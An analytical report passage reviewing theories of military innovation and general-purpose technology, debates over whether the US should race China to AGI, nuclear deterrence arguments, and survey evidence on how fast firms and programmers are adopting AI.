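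Horowitz replied in January 2015. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in their *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, quote him as saying that a group's founding date was what mattered. On his account, groups founded before suicide attacks appeared in 1981 should have been less likely to adopt them than later groups. This is reasonable, since a new group has no old methods to abandon. But later groups had also seen many more suicide attacks to imitate, and the founding date cannot separate the two explanations. Horowitz's new tests, which accounted for each group's last active year, did not solve this problem either.

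Gilli and Gilli also objected that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt suicide attacks as unable to do so, when some may never have wanted to. They proposed that groups turn to suicide attacks when they face an army too strong for ordinary tactics. To measure this, they counted the opposing army's tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. Groups that faced more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide attacks. When Gilli and Gilli included this measure, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

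Horowitz answered that armoured vehicles have little to do with the police stations and bases that suicide bombers usually attack, and that the data stopped in 2001. Gilli and Gilli replied that about 77 per cent of suicide attacks hit military, police or political targets, which governments usually protect. But a few very active groups could account for many of the attacks, so the figure is less useful for explaining why each group first took up the method.

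The criticism of the age measure is convincing, and it removes most of the statistical support this case gave the theory. Organisation may still have mattered, because a real effect could easily miss statistical significance when only 41 groups adopted the method. Gilli and Gilli themselves say that organisational problems slow the spread of other innovations, including drone warfare.

Measurement is a problem for the rest of the theory too. The Yale Review of International Studies warns that a researcher may infer from a force's success that it had enough organisational capital. It also points out that a force may have grown old because it was good at adapting. Horowitz estimates the organisational capital an innovation requires from the amount the first mover had. If the first mover had more than it needed, the innovation will look harder to adopt than it is. These problems make it difficult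 to rank today's armed forces in advance by their ability to adopt AI.

### How the theory applies to AI

Horowitz's 2018 article is about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He calls AI an enabling technology because people can build it into many things, including systems that steer drones, pick out vehicles in video or help commanders plan battles. In his terms, AI becomes a military innovation only when an armed force uses it to change how it fights, and he thought nobody had yet done so.

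The requirements for adopting AI therefore vary by use. The US military's Project Maven used algorithms to search drone footage, and Horowitz thought it fairly easy to adopt because it threatened no powerful group of officers. Swarms of cheap drones would be harder to adopt because they might do some of the work of expensive crewed aircraft, and an air force in which fighter pilots hold most of the senior posts has reasons to resist them.

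He gives two scenarios for how AI might spread between countries. In one, the uses that matter most to armed forces stay close to commercial products. Companies in many countries then have a reason to copy one another's advances, and governments can draw on the results. Developers publish research and release software, as Google did in 2015 with TensorFlow, its toolkit for building AI. Training a large system requires costly computers, but running the finished system takes much less computing power, and a copy costs almost nothing. Railways spread in a similar way in the nineteenth century. They had great military value, but merchants also wanted them for moving goods. Many countries therefore built dense networks, which prevented any one country from keeping a lasting lead.

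If AI follows that course, Horowitz thinks it could narrow the military gap between the United States and China, and between other countries. He expects competition to look more like the contest over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, which involved many countries and companies, than like the space race. However, armed forces with similar technology can still be very unequal. Many European armies had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly. Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, radios and aircraft in 1940, but Germany used them better and defeated the other two in France. Even if commercial AI makes equipment more equal, the outcome of a war could therefore still depend on how well each side organises its forces to use it.

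In the other scenario, the most valuable military uses of AI have no close commercial equivalent. Companies have little need for a system that coordinates a battle at machine speed. Even where a civilian version exists, as with image recognition, the military version has to withstand an enemy trying to deceive or hack it. Rivals would therefore have to steal the technology or develop it themselves. First movers would also gain if training military systems took more computing power than most countries could afford, or if using them required changes that other forces were slow to make. The contest would then be mainly among powers such as the United States, China and Russia, and their ranking could still change.

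Horowitz mentions AGI only briefly. He accepts that being first could matter if AGI locked in economic or military leadership, but he thinks one country is unlikely to get far enough ahead to secure the benefits before others catch up. He gives little argument for this, because AGI was outside the article's subject.

He also thinks governments may race whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. When an advance is hard to copy, each government fears being left behind for a long time, and when it is easy to copy, each has to keep advancing to keep up. Governments can use satellites to watch a rival build an aircraft carrier, but its progress in software is much harder to see, so they may assume the worst. Showing that no first mover will keep its lead would therefore not be enough to stop a race.

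### How electricity changed armed forces

In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who was then at DeepMind, draw on the economic theory of general-purpose technologies. They argue that scholars have spent too much time on weapons such as the aircraft carrier and too little on technologies that reach every part of an armed force. They call the change such a technology brings a general-purpose military transformation. This transformation, they argue, works through many applications across the armed forces, raises the productivity of the industry that supplies them, and has its main effects after a long delay.

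Ding and Dafoe test the idea on electricity from the mid-1800s to the First World War, with some later evidence. People at the time expected electrical weapons. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance and guns would be obsolete. Armed forces instead used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio, and better ways to aim and fire guns. They then began to jam and intercept enemy radio signals. Russian operators jammed Japanese naval signals in 1904, and British listening stations tracked German submarines during the First World War.

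Electricity affected military power indirectly, through factories. Electric motors made mass production easier, and American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany together. The United States also had a large population and factories that no enemy could bomb, so the figure illustrates why industrial productivity matters in war but doesn't measure how much electricity contributed.

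To measure the delay, Ding and Dafoe trace when armed forces first brought particular uses of electricity into service and when those uses became widespread. They compare these dates with the submarine's because it was important and appeared at about the same time but was not a general-purpose technology.

| Technology | First in service | Widespread use | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
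| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | 20 years |
| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | Early 1870s | 1914 (half the battle fleet) | 40 years |
| Submarines in the leading navies | 1900 | 1913 | 13 years |

The adoption dates are consistent with the claim that a general-purpose technology takes a long time to transform armed forces as a whole, because new uses keep appearing and each branch starts at a different date. Radar, one of the most valuable military uses of electricity, arrived only in the 1940s. The dates do not show that every use spreads slowly, since naval radio took about as long to become common as the submarine did. An armed force could therefore gain a lot from one application of AI within about fifteen years and still be decades away from using AI throughout.

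### Why Britain did better than Russia

Ding and Dafoe also think some armed forces gain more than others because they have better access to a strong civilian industry. Most uses of a general-purpose technology are civilian, so most of the money and skilled people are outside the armed forces. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts, but American industry was moving to alternating current, and running a separate system became so expensive that the army gradually adopted the civilian standard.

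Britain and Russia are the main test of whether armed forces depend on domestic industry to use a new technology. Britain had a strong electrical industry, and its forces used radio and electrical fire control effectively in the First World War. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. It had no leading electrical companies and bought essential parts abroad, and its own factories could not replace them when the war cut off imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers in the battle.

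The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this. It paid for research, trained scientists, subsidised companies and tested equipment. It had some successes, including electric mines that Japan sent a delegation to study in 1877. But the specialists who worked on the mines were one of the few such groups in the country, and Ding and Dafoe conclude that even a capable military cannot electrify itself without a broad industry to support it.

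Russia was poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been worse at adopting anything new. Ding and Dafoe test this by looking at submarines. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and in 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 for British submarines there. Russia was closer to Britain in submarines than in electricity, which makes general backwardness a less likely explanation for the gap in electricity.

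The comparison is useful, but it rules out less than Ding and Dafoe want. The Russian army failed at Tannenberg, but the navy operated the submarines and may have been better run. Only a small British flotilla operated in the Baltic, far from home, so the number of ships it sank is a poor measure of British ability. Russia's submarines also depended to some extent on civilian industry. Ding and Dafoe say in a footnote that Russia relied on Germany for the diesel-electric engines, a weakness that the war exposed.

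Their own evidence also gives Horowitz some support, because the US Navy had the organisational trouble he describes despite the country's very strong electrical industry. The navy could have begun fitting radio in 1899, but it took about 15 years to integrate radio fully because senior officers thought that orders from shore would weaken their authority aboard ship.

### Whether AI will narrow or widen military gaps

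Ding and Dafoe direct part of their argument against Horowitz and Daniel Drezner, who had also written that general-purpose technologies tend to reduce the differences between countries. They argue that a technology can spread quickly among civilians around the world but slowly within a weak country's armed forces. In their view, a military that buys one dynamo has not adopted electricity. They expect AI to reinforce the existing balance of power if the strongest militaries also have the strongest links to civilian AI.

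The two predictions conflict less than they first appear to, because both are conditional. Horowitz says gaps may narrow if military AI stays close to commercial AI, but he allows that high computing costs could instead extend the lead of rich countries. Ding and Dafoe's prediction is of little use for comparing the United States and China until someone has compared how well each military draws on its civilian industry, because both countries have strong AI companies. Ding and Dafoe cite research that found weak links between China's military and its civilian information technology sector, but that research dates from 2013.

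Both predictions could come true at the same time. Many countries might soon have good software for recognising targets in drone footage, while only a few used AI throughout their logistics, intelligence, maintenance and planning. The gap between countries would then be smaller in drones but larger across their armed forces as a whole.

Other work suggests that technological leads may also be growing because advanced weapons have become harder to imitate. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019) describes a later article in which Gilli and Gilli attribute this difficulty to the complex industrial base that such weapons now need. Their argument applies most closely to Horowitz's scenario of AI built specially for military use, and less to commercial software that an armed force can download.

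To decide between the two predictions, researchers would have to follow several armed forces over many years and count how many of their units use AI in ordinary work and for how many purposes. Counting purchases and demonstrations would not be enough, for the reason Ding and Dafoe give about the dynamo. The most informative countries would be those for which the two theories predict different outcomes. If a country with money and flexible armed forces but a weak AI industry kept up with the leaders across many uses, that would count against Ding and Dafoe's theory, whereas a few isolated successes, like Russia's mines, would support it. If the rigid armed forces of a country with excellent AI companies adopted AI widely, organisational capital would matter less than Horowitz thinks.

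Researchers would also need to know whether foreign technology can make up for a weak industry at home. Russia could not easily replace imported transformers in wartime, but a country that already has a copy of an AI model can keep running it after the supplier cuts off access, if it has the chips and people who can adapt the model. The lesson from Russia's electrical industry will apply only in part to AI if armed forces can do this for years, including during a war, but it will apply well if they fall behind because they lack engineers, replacement chips or newer models.

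Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in their conclusion that a single case is limited evidence, and they offer it as a starting point for further research. They also say that AI differs from electricity in important ways, including that some AI systems can act autonomously, and that the lessons depend on how closely today's military competition resembles that of the late nineteenth century. They do not examine what autonomy would change. Electrical equipment did not select targets, so the electricity case offers no evidence on how armed forces would manage a technology that does.

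They nevertheless estimate that if AI follows the timetable of electricity, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They criticise forecasts of substantial change within ten or twenty years, including one of Horowitz's, for confusing fast technical progress with fast adoption. But they also cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity faster than older ones did. Their estimate is also for a transformation of the whole armed forces, and some military uses of AI could become important within Horowitz's timeframe. The British navy, for example, had a working radio network 14 years after it first fitted the equipment.

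## The argument from slow adoption against racing to AGI

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in September 2025, Horowitz and Kahn base their advice to the US government on the idea that technologies change power slowly. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Donald Trump that AGI would arrive during his second term, and Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI. Horowitz and Kahn describe the case for racing as a belief in a finish line, where whoever builds AGI first gets the profits, the discoveries and the weapons, and the runner-up gets nothing.

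Their reply rests on four premises:

1. AGI has no agreed definition, so nobody knows where the finish line is.
2. AGI is not imminent, and AI will probably keep improving step by step.
3. Even a transformative AI affects a country's power only as people adopt it.
4. No country or company keeps a lasting lead in such a technology.

They conclude that the United States should treat the contest with China as a marathon and not let the pursuit of AGI delay the practical use of AI.

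Only the premises about adoption and lasting leads come from the theories of Ding and Horowitz. The premise about definitions is a point about language, and the claim that AGI is not imminent is a forecast of what engineers will be able to build. The theories explain what happens once a technology exists. Someone who knew how slowly factories would electrify could not have worked out from this when engineers would build a practical generator. Similarly, we cannot use the history of machine tools and aircraft carriers to predict when AI will match a human researcher.

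### Definitions, adoption and leads

Horowitz and Kahn think the lack of a definition makes any policy built around AGI dubious. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) made a similar complaint two months earlier, calling AGI an arbitrary term that may matter to the industry but is irrelevant to the main questions of AI policy. This is a good objection to a government's promise to reach AGI by a certain date, because the government could not tell whether it had succeeded. It is a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner, whose argument requires only a system that can do an AI researcher's job. It is also a problem for Horowitz and Kahn's own forecast, since nobody can say that AGI is far away without some idea of what it is. They do describe AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognition, including the ability to learn new things.

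They cite the history of electricity to show that adoption takes a long time. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electrical, Alessandro Volta made the first battery in 1799, Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, and most homes got power outlets many years later. But more than a century of this history is science and invention. Adoption came afterward, and Paul David estimated that it took about forty years in American factories. A critic could accept that lag and still think the earlier stages of AI are nearly over.

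Electricity is also their main evidence about leads, because no single inventor or company captured the world market or stopped others from innovating. They add that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Huawei are increasingly keeping pace with American ones. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, also argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance. On the AGI-centred account, however, a lead lasts because the leader's AI does the research that produces the next AI. Electricity never did the work of electrical engineers, and none of the earlier technologies could have shown whether this would happen with AI.

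### The forecast a year later

Horowitz and Kahn expected competition over AI to last a generation rather than a few more years. They based this forecast on the weaknesses of the models available in 2025. They thought the best ones still had many of the problems of 2022 models, including shallow reasoning, poor performance on unfamiliar problems, no long-term memory and no ability to keep learning. They saw GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a normal advance.

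The weaknesses of one year's models are uncertain evidence about later models. Some weaknesses may also matter less than they seem to, since engineers may be able to compensate for part of a model's poor memory with the software around it. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026, as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.

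Progress can also be gradual and still fast. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it more than triples in a year, so a model can look like a normal advance, as GPT-5 did to Horowitz and Kahn, and still be part of a very steep trend. But the trend could slow or speed up, and a system that fails half the time needs someone to check its work.

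A contributor to Lawfare cites older surveys in which AI researchers, on average, did not expect an even chance of fully automating human labour until the 2100s, much later than the dates given in the AGI-centred account. But an AI could transform AI research, or break into a rival's computers, long before it could do all human work.

Some people in the industry expect much faster progress. In March 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the lights were "flashing yellow for a software explosion". He was recommending a post in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra admitted that she had again underestimated AI's capabilities. Anthropic gains from such expectations, but METR's trend also points to rapid progress.

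The forecast has not failed, because none of these results shows that a system can do everything people can. But Horowitz and Kahn's reasons for it have become much weaker, especially the claim that models were barely improving at reasoning and at solving unfamiliar problems. The date matters a good deal for policy, and a contributor to Lawfare argues that even a ten-year delay from the forecasts of AGI by 2027 would change what governments should do.

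### If AGI comes soon

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the argument depends on the AGI forecast. Suppose a government believes there is a 5 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, and a 20 per cent chance that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. The chance that the race has a lasting winner is then 1 per cent (0.05 × 0.20). If the government raises its estimate for AGI to 50 per cent, the chance of a lasting winner rises to 10 per cent. To bring that back to 1 per cent, the government would have to lower its estimate of a lasting advantage from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. A few industrial revolutions and military innovations can support the view that lasting advantages are unlikely, but they cannot justify that much confidence. The calculation leaves out the harms of racing, such as accidents and neglected adoption, which could make the race a mistake even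 at 10 per cent.

Horowitz and Kahn's practical recommendations depend much less on when AGI arrives. They want to train public employees to use AI, improve the government's computers and data, and give university researchers access to computing power. Most of this would be useful whether AGI took three years or thirty, and a government with poor data would get less out of a better model. The main exception is if AGI itself could quickly do the work of fitting AI into an organisation, because early spending on adoption would then buy only a short head start.

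The premise about adoption holds for some uses of AI and not others. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman compares AI companies to carmakers who raise the top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers but not to ordinary motorists. He thinks the effect on the whole economy will depend on how people use AI in their jobs. He also doubts that one company will dominate as Facebook did, because a person can use one chatbot while their friends use another. For cybersecurity and military espionage, however, he says that having the very best model is really important and the second best may not work. A small team of specialists could use such a model without reorganising an army. Under Horowitz's earlier theory, these low organisational demands mean that rivals should catch up fairly quickly. Even so, a short advantage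 in espionage or hacking could do great damage.

How quickly rivals catch up therefore matters, and the current evidence partly supports each side. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI, so the small gap supports Horowitz and Kahn's view that leaders cannot easily pull away. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a popular coding test in July 2026 and was roughly as good as a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before. But China hasn't closed the gap in almost two years of trying, and 80,000 Hours argues that it keeps up only with the help of American chips. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) quotes Jensen Huang, whose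 company Nvidia sells those chips, as saying that China was "nanoseconds behind", which was an exaggeration.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar figure. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said that every month counts. Horowitz and Kahn can reply that a rival who is always six months behind will soon have whatever the leader has. That reply works if AI research continues at a steady speed, but not if AI greatly speeds up the leader's research, as the AGI-centred account expects. There is no sign of this in a gap that has stayed at about six months, but the gap could still grow if AI took over most of the research.

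Some people who take AGI seriously want a lead for a different reason. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible to have the "breathing room" to slow down. Horowitz and Kahn's premise about lasting leads doesn't refute this argument, because a one-year lead would serve this purpose even if it later disappeared. Qian raises a better objection in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before the United States could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, because people anxious about China will always find some area where it seems to be winning.

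Another reply is that a country does not have to choose between better models and wider use. The economist Diana Choyleva, in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that they reinforce each other, since a capable model that costs little to run can go into factories, vehicles and robots. She cites an estimate that DeepSeek's V4-Flash costs three cents per benchmark test, compared with $3.16 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Horowitz and Kahn partly agree. They say spending on research, chips and electricity supply helps both adoption and AGI, and that some of the best policies for AI leadership today will bring more advanced systems sooner. They therefore disagree with advocates of racing mainly about what to do when the two aims compete, for example when a company must choose whether to use its chips to train a larger model or serve more customers.

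They also contrast America's interest in AGI with the Chinese government's main aim of putting existing AI to use. That contrast has become less reliable. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* explains that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and that it was safe to read Beijing's plans that way in 2017. But China's latest Five-Year Plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs also had the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and ChinaTalk finds that most Chinese scientists do not expect a rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion. China may therefore be pursuing AGI without accepting the whole AGI-centred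 account.

Whether adoption is slow also depends on what it is compared with. The title of Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026) compares it with diplomacy. Armed forces may take decades to reorganise around AI and still adopt it faster than governments can agree on rules.

### Lindsay's argument from judgement

Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology rejects the AGI-centred account for a reason largely unrelated to the speed of adoption. In a November 2025 essay, he puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. By AGI he means a single system better than people in every area of thought. He accepts that AI will beat people at many specific tasks, as it already does at chess.

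Lindsay uses the OODA loop, a military model that divides decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can do much of the observing, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing information by statistical prediction. But someone still has to judge what the goals are and what is worth risking for them. Lindsay thinks machines cannot do this because they have no commitments and nothing to lose. He borrows the point from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay sees war as a struggle between people resolved to kill and die, and he thinks automating more of it will make armed forces depend even more on human judgement.

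Better test scores would not refute Lindsay's argument, because a system can solve a puzzle without caring about anything. For the same reason, the argument does little to show that a lead in AI would be harmless. A government can supply the goals itself. If officers decide to disable an enemy's air defences, an AI would not need to be committed to their cause to find the flaws in the software. The argument is more useful as a warning to commanders who might expect a machine to exercise judgement for them. Lindsay worries that leaders will expect too much of AI and stumble into long wars that it fails to win.

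Lindsay also accuses people who predict AGI of contradicting themselves. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who write that AI will become a key determinant of world order and also that it is a destabilising force. Any conclusion follows logically from a contradiction, and Lindsay thinks this explains why stories about AGI can support any prediction. But a technology can strengthen order in one place and weaken it in another, so both claims may be true. His observation that AI companies and defence contractors profit from exaggeration is a good reason to check their claims, though it does not show that the claims are false.

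### The Perry World House conference

Many specialists in international security share at least part of Horowitz and Kahn's view. In October 2025 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, brought together experts on AI, international relations and national security. Henry and Shattuck, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, report that participants criticised the "AGI race" for having unclear timelines and measures of progress, and no definition of victory. They expected AGI to emerge gradually and to reinforce the existing distribution of power. They thought the country that spread AI most successfully would probably win. They also expected armed forces, which change slowly, to compete mainly over who could test, integrate and maintain AI.

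The participants gave more weight to the resources behind AI than Horowitz and Kahn did. They suggested tracking a country's computing power, secure energy supply and access to critical minerals instead of how close it is to AGI. Anyone trying to build AGI would want the same resources, so a country could follow this advice and end up in much the same race.

The report is useful evidence of what invited specialists thought, but it adds little independent support. Henry and Shattuck cite *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* for the suggestion that excitement about AGI may give way to politics and warfare as usual. The centre had also just published the collection on the AGI race that Horowitz co-edited. The conference took place before Anthropic built Claude Mythos.

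### Nuclear weapons and the value of being first

The political scientist James Fearon reaches a conclusion close to Horowitz and Kahn's without assuming that AGI is distant or that AI will spread slowly. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, part of the collection by Mitre and colleagues, he argues that even a country with AGI could not safely invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. He allows for superintelligence and says his arguments do not depend critically on when it arrives.

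Nuclear weapons matter, Fearon argues, because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is about 7 per cent the size of America's and 2 per cent the size of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it has fewer resources. Even a country made enormously rich by AGI could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

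AGI could change this only if it allowed a country to destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once or to block nearly every weapon the rival launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If the rival had only ten submarines and the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

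The attempts might not be independent, however. In the kind of cyberattack that Aschenbrenner imagines, a flaw in a shared communications system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that this damage would probably be temporary and that states can cut their nuclear systems off from outside networks more thoroughly. They could also deploy decoys or, if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, put missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal. States could counter a missile shield with missiles that change course unpredictably or by smuggling bombs into the defender's cities. Fearon admits that these measures would create new dangers and that he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers this last possibility fanciful.

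Slow adoption is part of Fearon's argument. He points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until people build the factories and armed forces learn to operate the drones, and he expects such delays almost every time. The delays also give a rival time to protect its forces. Fearon's case would be weakest if automation let the leader build and use new weapons faster than its rival could respond, which is what Aschenbrenner expects.

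Fearon's conclusion also allows that a lead in AGI could be valuable. Countries without nuclear weapons cannot rely on this protection, and even nuclear powers may not risk a nuclear war over territory that matters less to them. Fearon says better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly strengthen conventional attacks, at least for a time.

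Other contributors to the collection are less reassured. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, and he warns that a government may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks countries will need more than a few years to integrate it widely. Still, he argues that the risk of war depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. China's leaders might be content to let the United States build AGI first, then copy it and try to make better use of it. They would have little reason to attack American data centres if they believed Horowitz and Kahn, but they might attack if they believed Aschenbrenner, even though Fearon was right.

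## How fast AI is being adopted

Horowitz and Kahn's case against racing holds only if AI adoption is slow, and whether it is slow depends on what people count as adoption. If an accountancy firm gives its staff a chatbot, they have access on the first day. After a few months, half of them may be regular users who open it every week to draft letters. Later, the partners may reorganise the work by changing who prepares the accounts, who checks them and how much the firm charges. Measured output rises only when the firm serves more clients with the same staff, or the same clients at a lower cost.

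Access to AI can spread quickly because most of the equipment was already in place, and a new user needs only a phone and an internet connection. Regular use can also spread quickly, since an employee can start using a chatbot without asking a manager. Reorganising work is slower because many people have to agree to it, including some who will lose authority or their jobs. The slowest step then limits output. If a chatbot drafts accounts in a minute but a partner takes a day to check them, the firm will finish little more than before.

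Different measures of AI adoption can give very different results. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan reports that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are exactly a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the gain appears to have been calculated from time spent using AI rather than from measurements of what people produced.

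### People and firms that use AI

OpenAI said on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Chinese technology site ITHome, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists earlier company figures, including 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that the total had already reached 1.2 billion by late September 2026. Growth may therefore have slowed in the autumn, or OpenAI may have kept using the same round number.

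These are OpenAI's own counts, and someone who asks a single question counts as much as a programmer who works with ChatGPT all day. The figures are good evidence of access and fair evidence of regular use, but they don't measure how anyone's work has changed.

The best series on AI use by American firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a national sample of employers every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". The share of firms reporting such use rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, including tasks such as writing advertisements or sorting tax records, and the figure became 17.3 per cent.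 Most of that seven-point jump in two months came from the new wording, so Dror Poleg, who charts the survey, shows a break in the series at that point.

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, on the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. The share rose among firms with at least 20 employees and barely changed among smaller ones. It was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the rate at about 40 per cent in the information industry and 14 per cent in retail.

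Counting firms makes AI use look rarer than it is in the economy, since most firms are small. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18 per cent of firms used AI but that these firms had 32 per cent of the employees. That 32 per cent can include people who don't use AI themselves, because a firm counts as a user if anyone there uses AI in the firm's business.

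Firms do not expect a sudden change in AI use. In the spring of 2026, between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using AI within six months. Such plans have been a reasonable guide to actual use before. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9 per cent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June matched that figure.

The consulting firm McKinsey found much higher adoption than the Census survey did. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,719 people in May and June, in which nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. The figures differ largely because the two surveys reached different kinds of organisation. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 36 per cent of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations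 with revenue above $1 billion, while the Census survey also covers corner shops and small builders.

McKinsey's survey is more useful for what happens after a firm starts using AI. It covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Among large organisations, 40 per cent were scaling agents (using them beyond trials) in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Agents had also reached few parts of most businesses. Of all respondents, 10 per cent reported scaling them in software engineering and only 3 per cent in manufacturing.

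Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to it, about the same as in 2025. About 6 per cent credited AI with at least 5 per cent of earnings and called its effect significant. Their organisations were more likely than others to have redesigned work around AI, which fits David's account of electrified factories. But well-run firms may both redesign their work and earn more, whatever AI contributes.

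Each response is one person's opinion of a whole organisation, and the company that collected the responses sells advice on AI. The respondents also tend to expect change too soon. The share who predicted in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a year later that it had.

### From writing code to releasing software

Software shows most clearly how gains from AI shrink before reaching customers, because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. This avoided a comparison with supposed non-users in 2026, many of whom were probably using AI privately.

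The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and accept changes, and a release is a finished version for users.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
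|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

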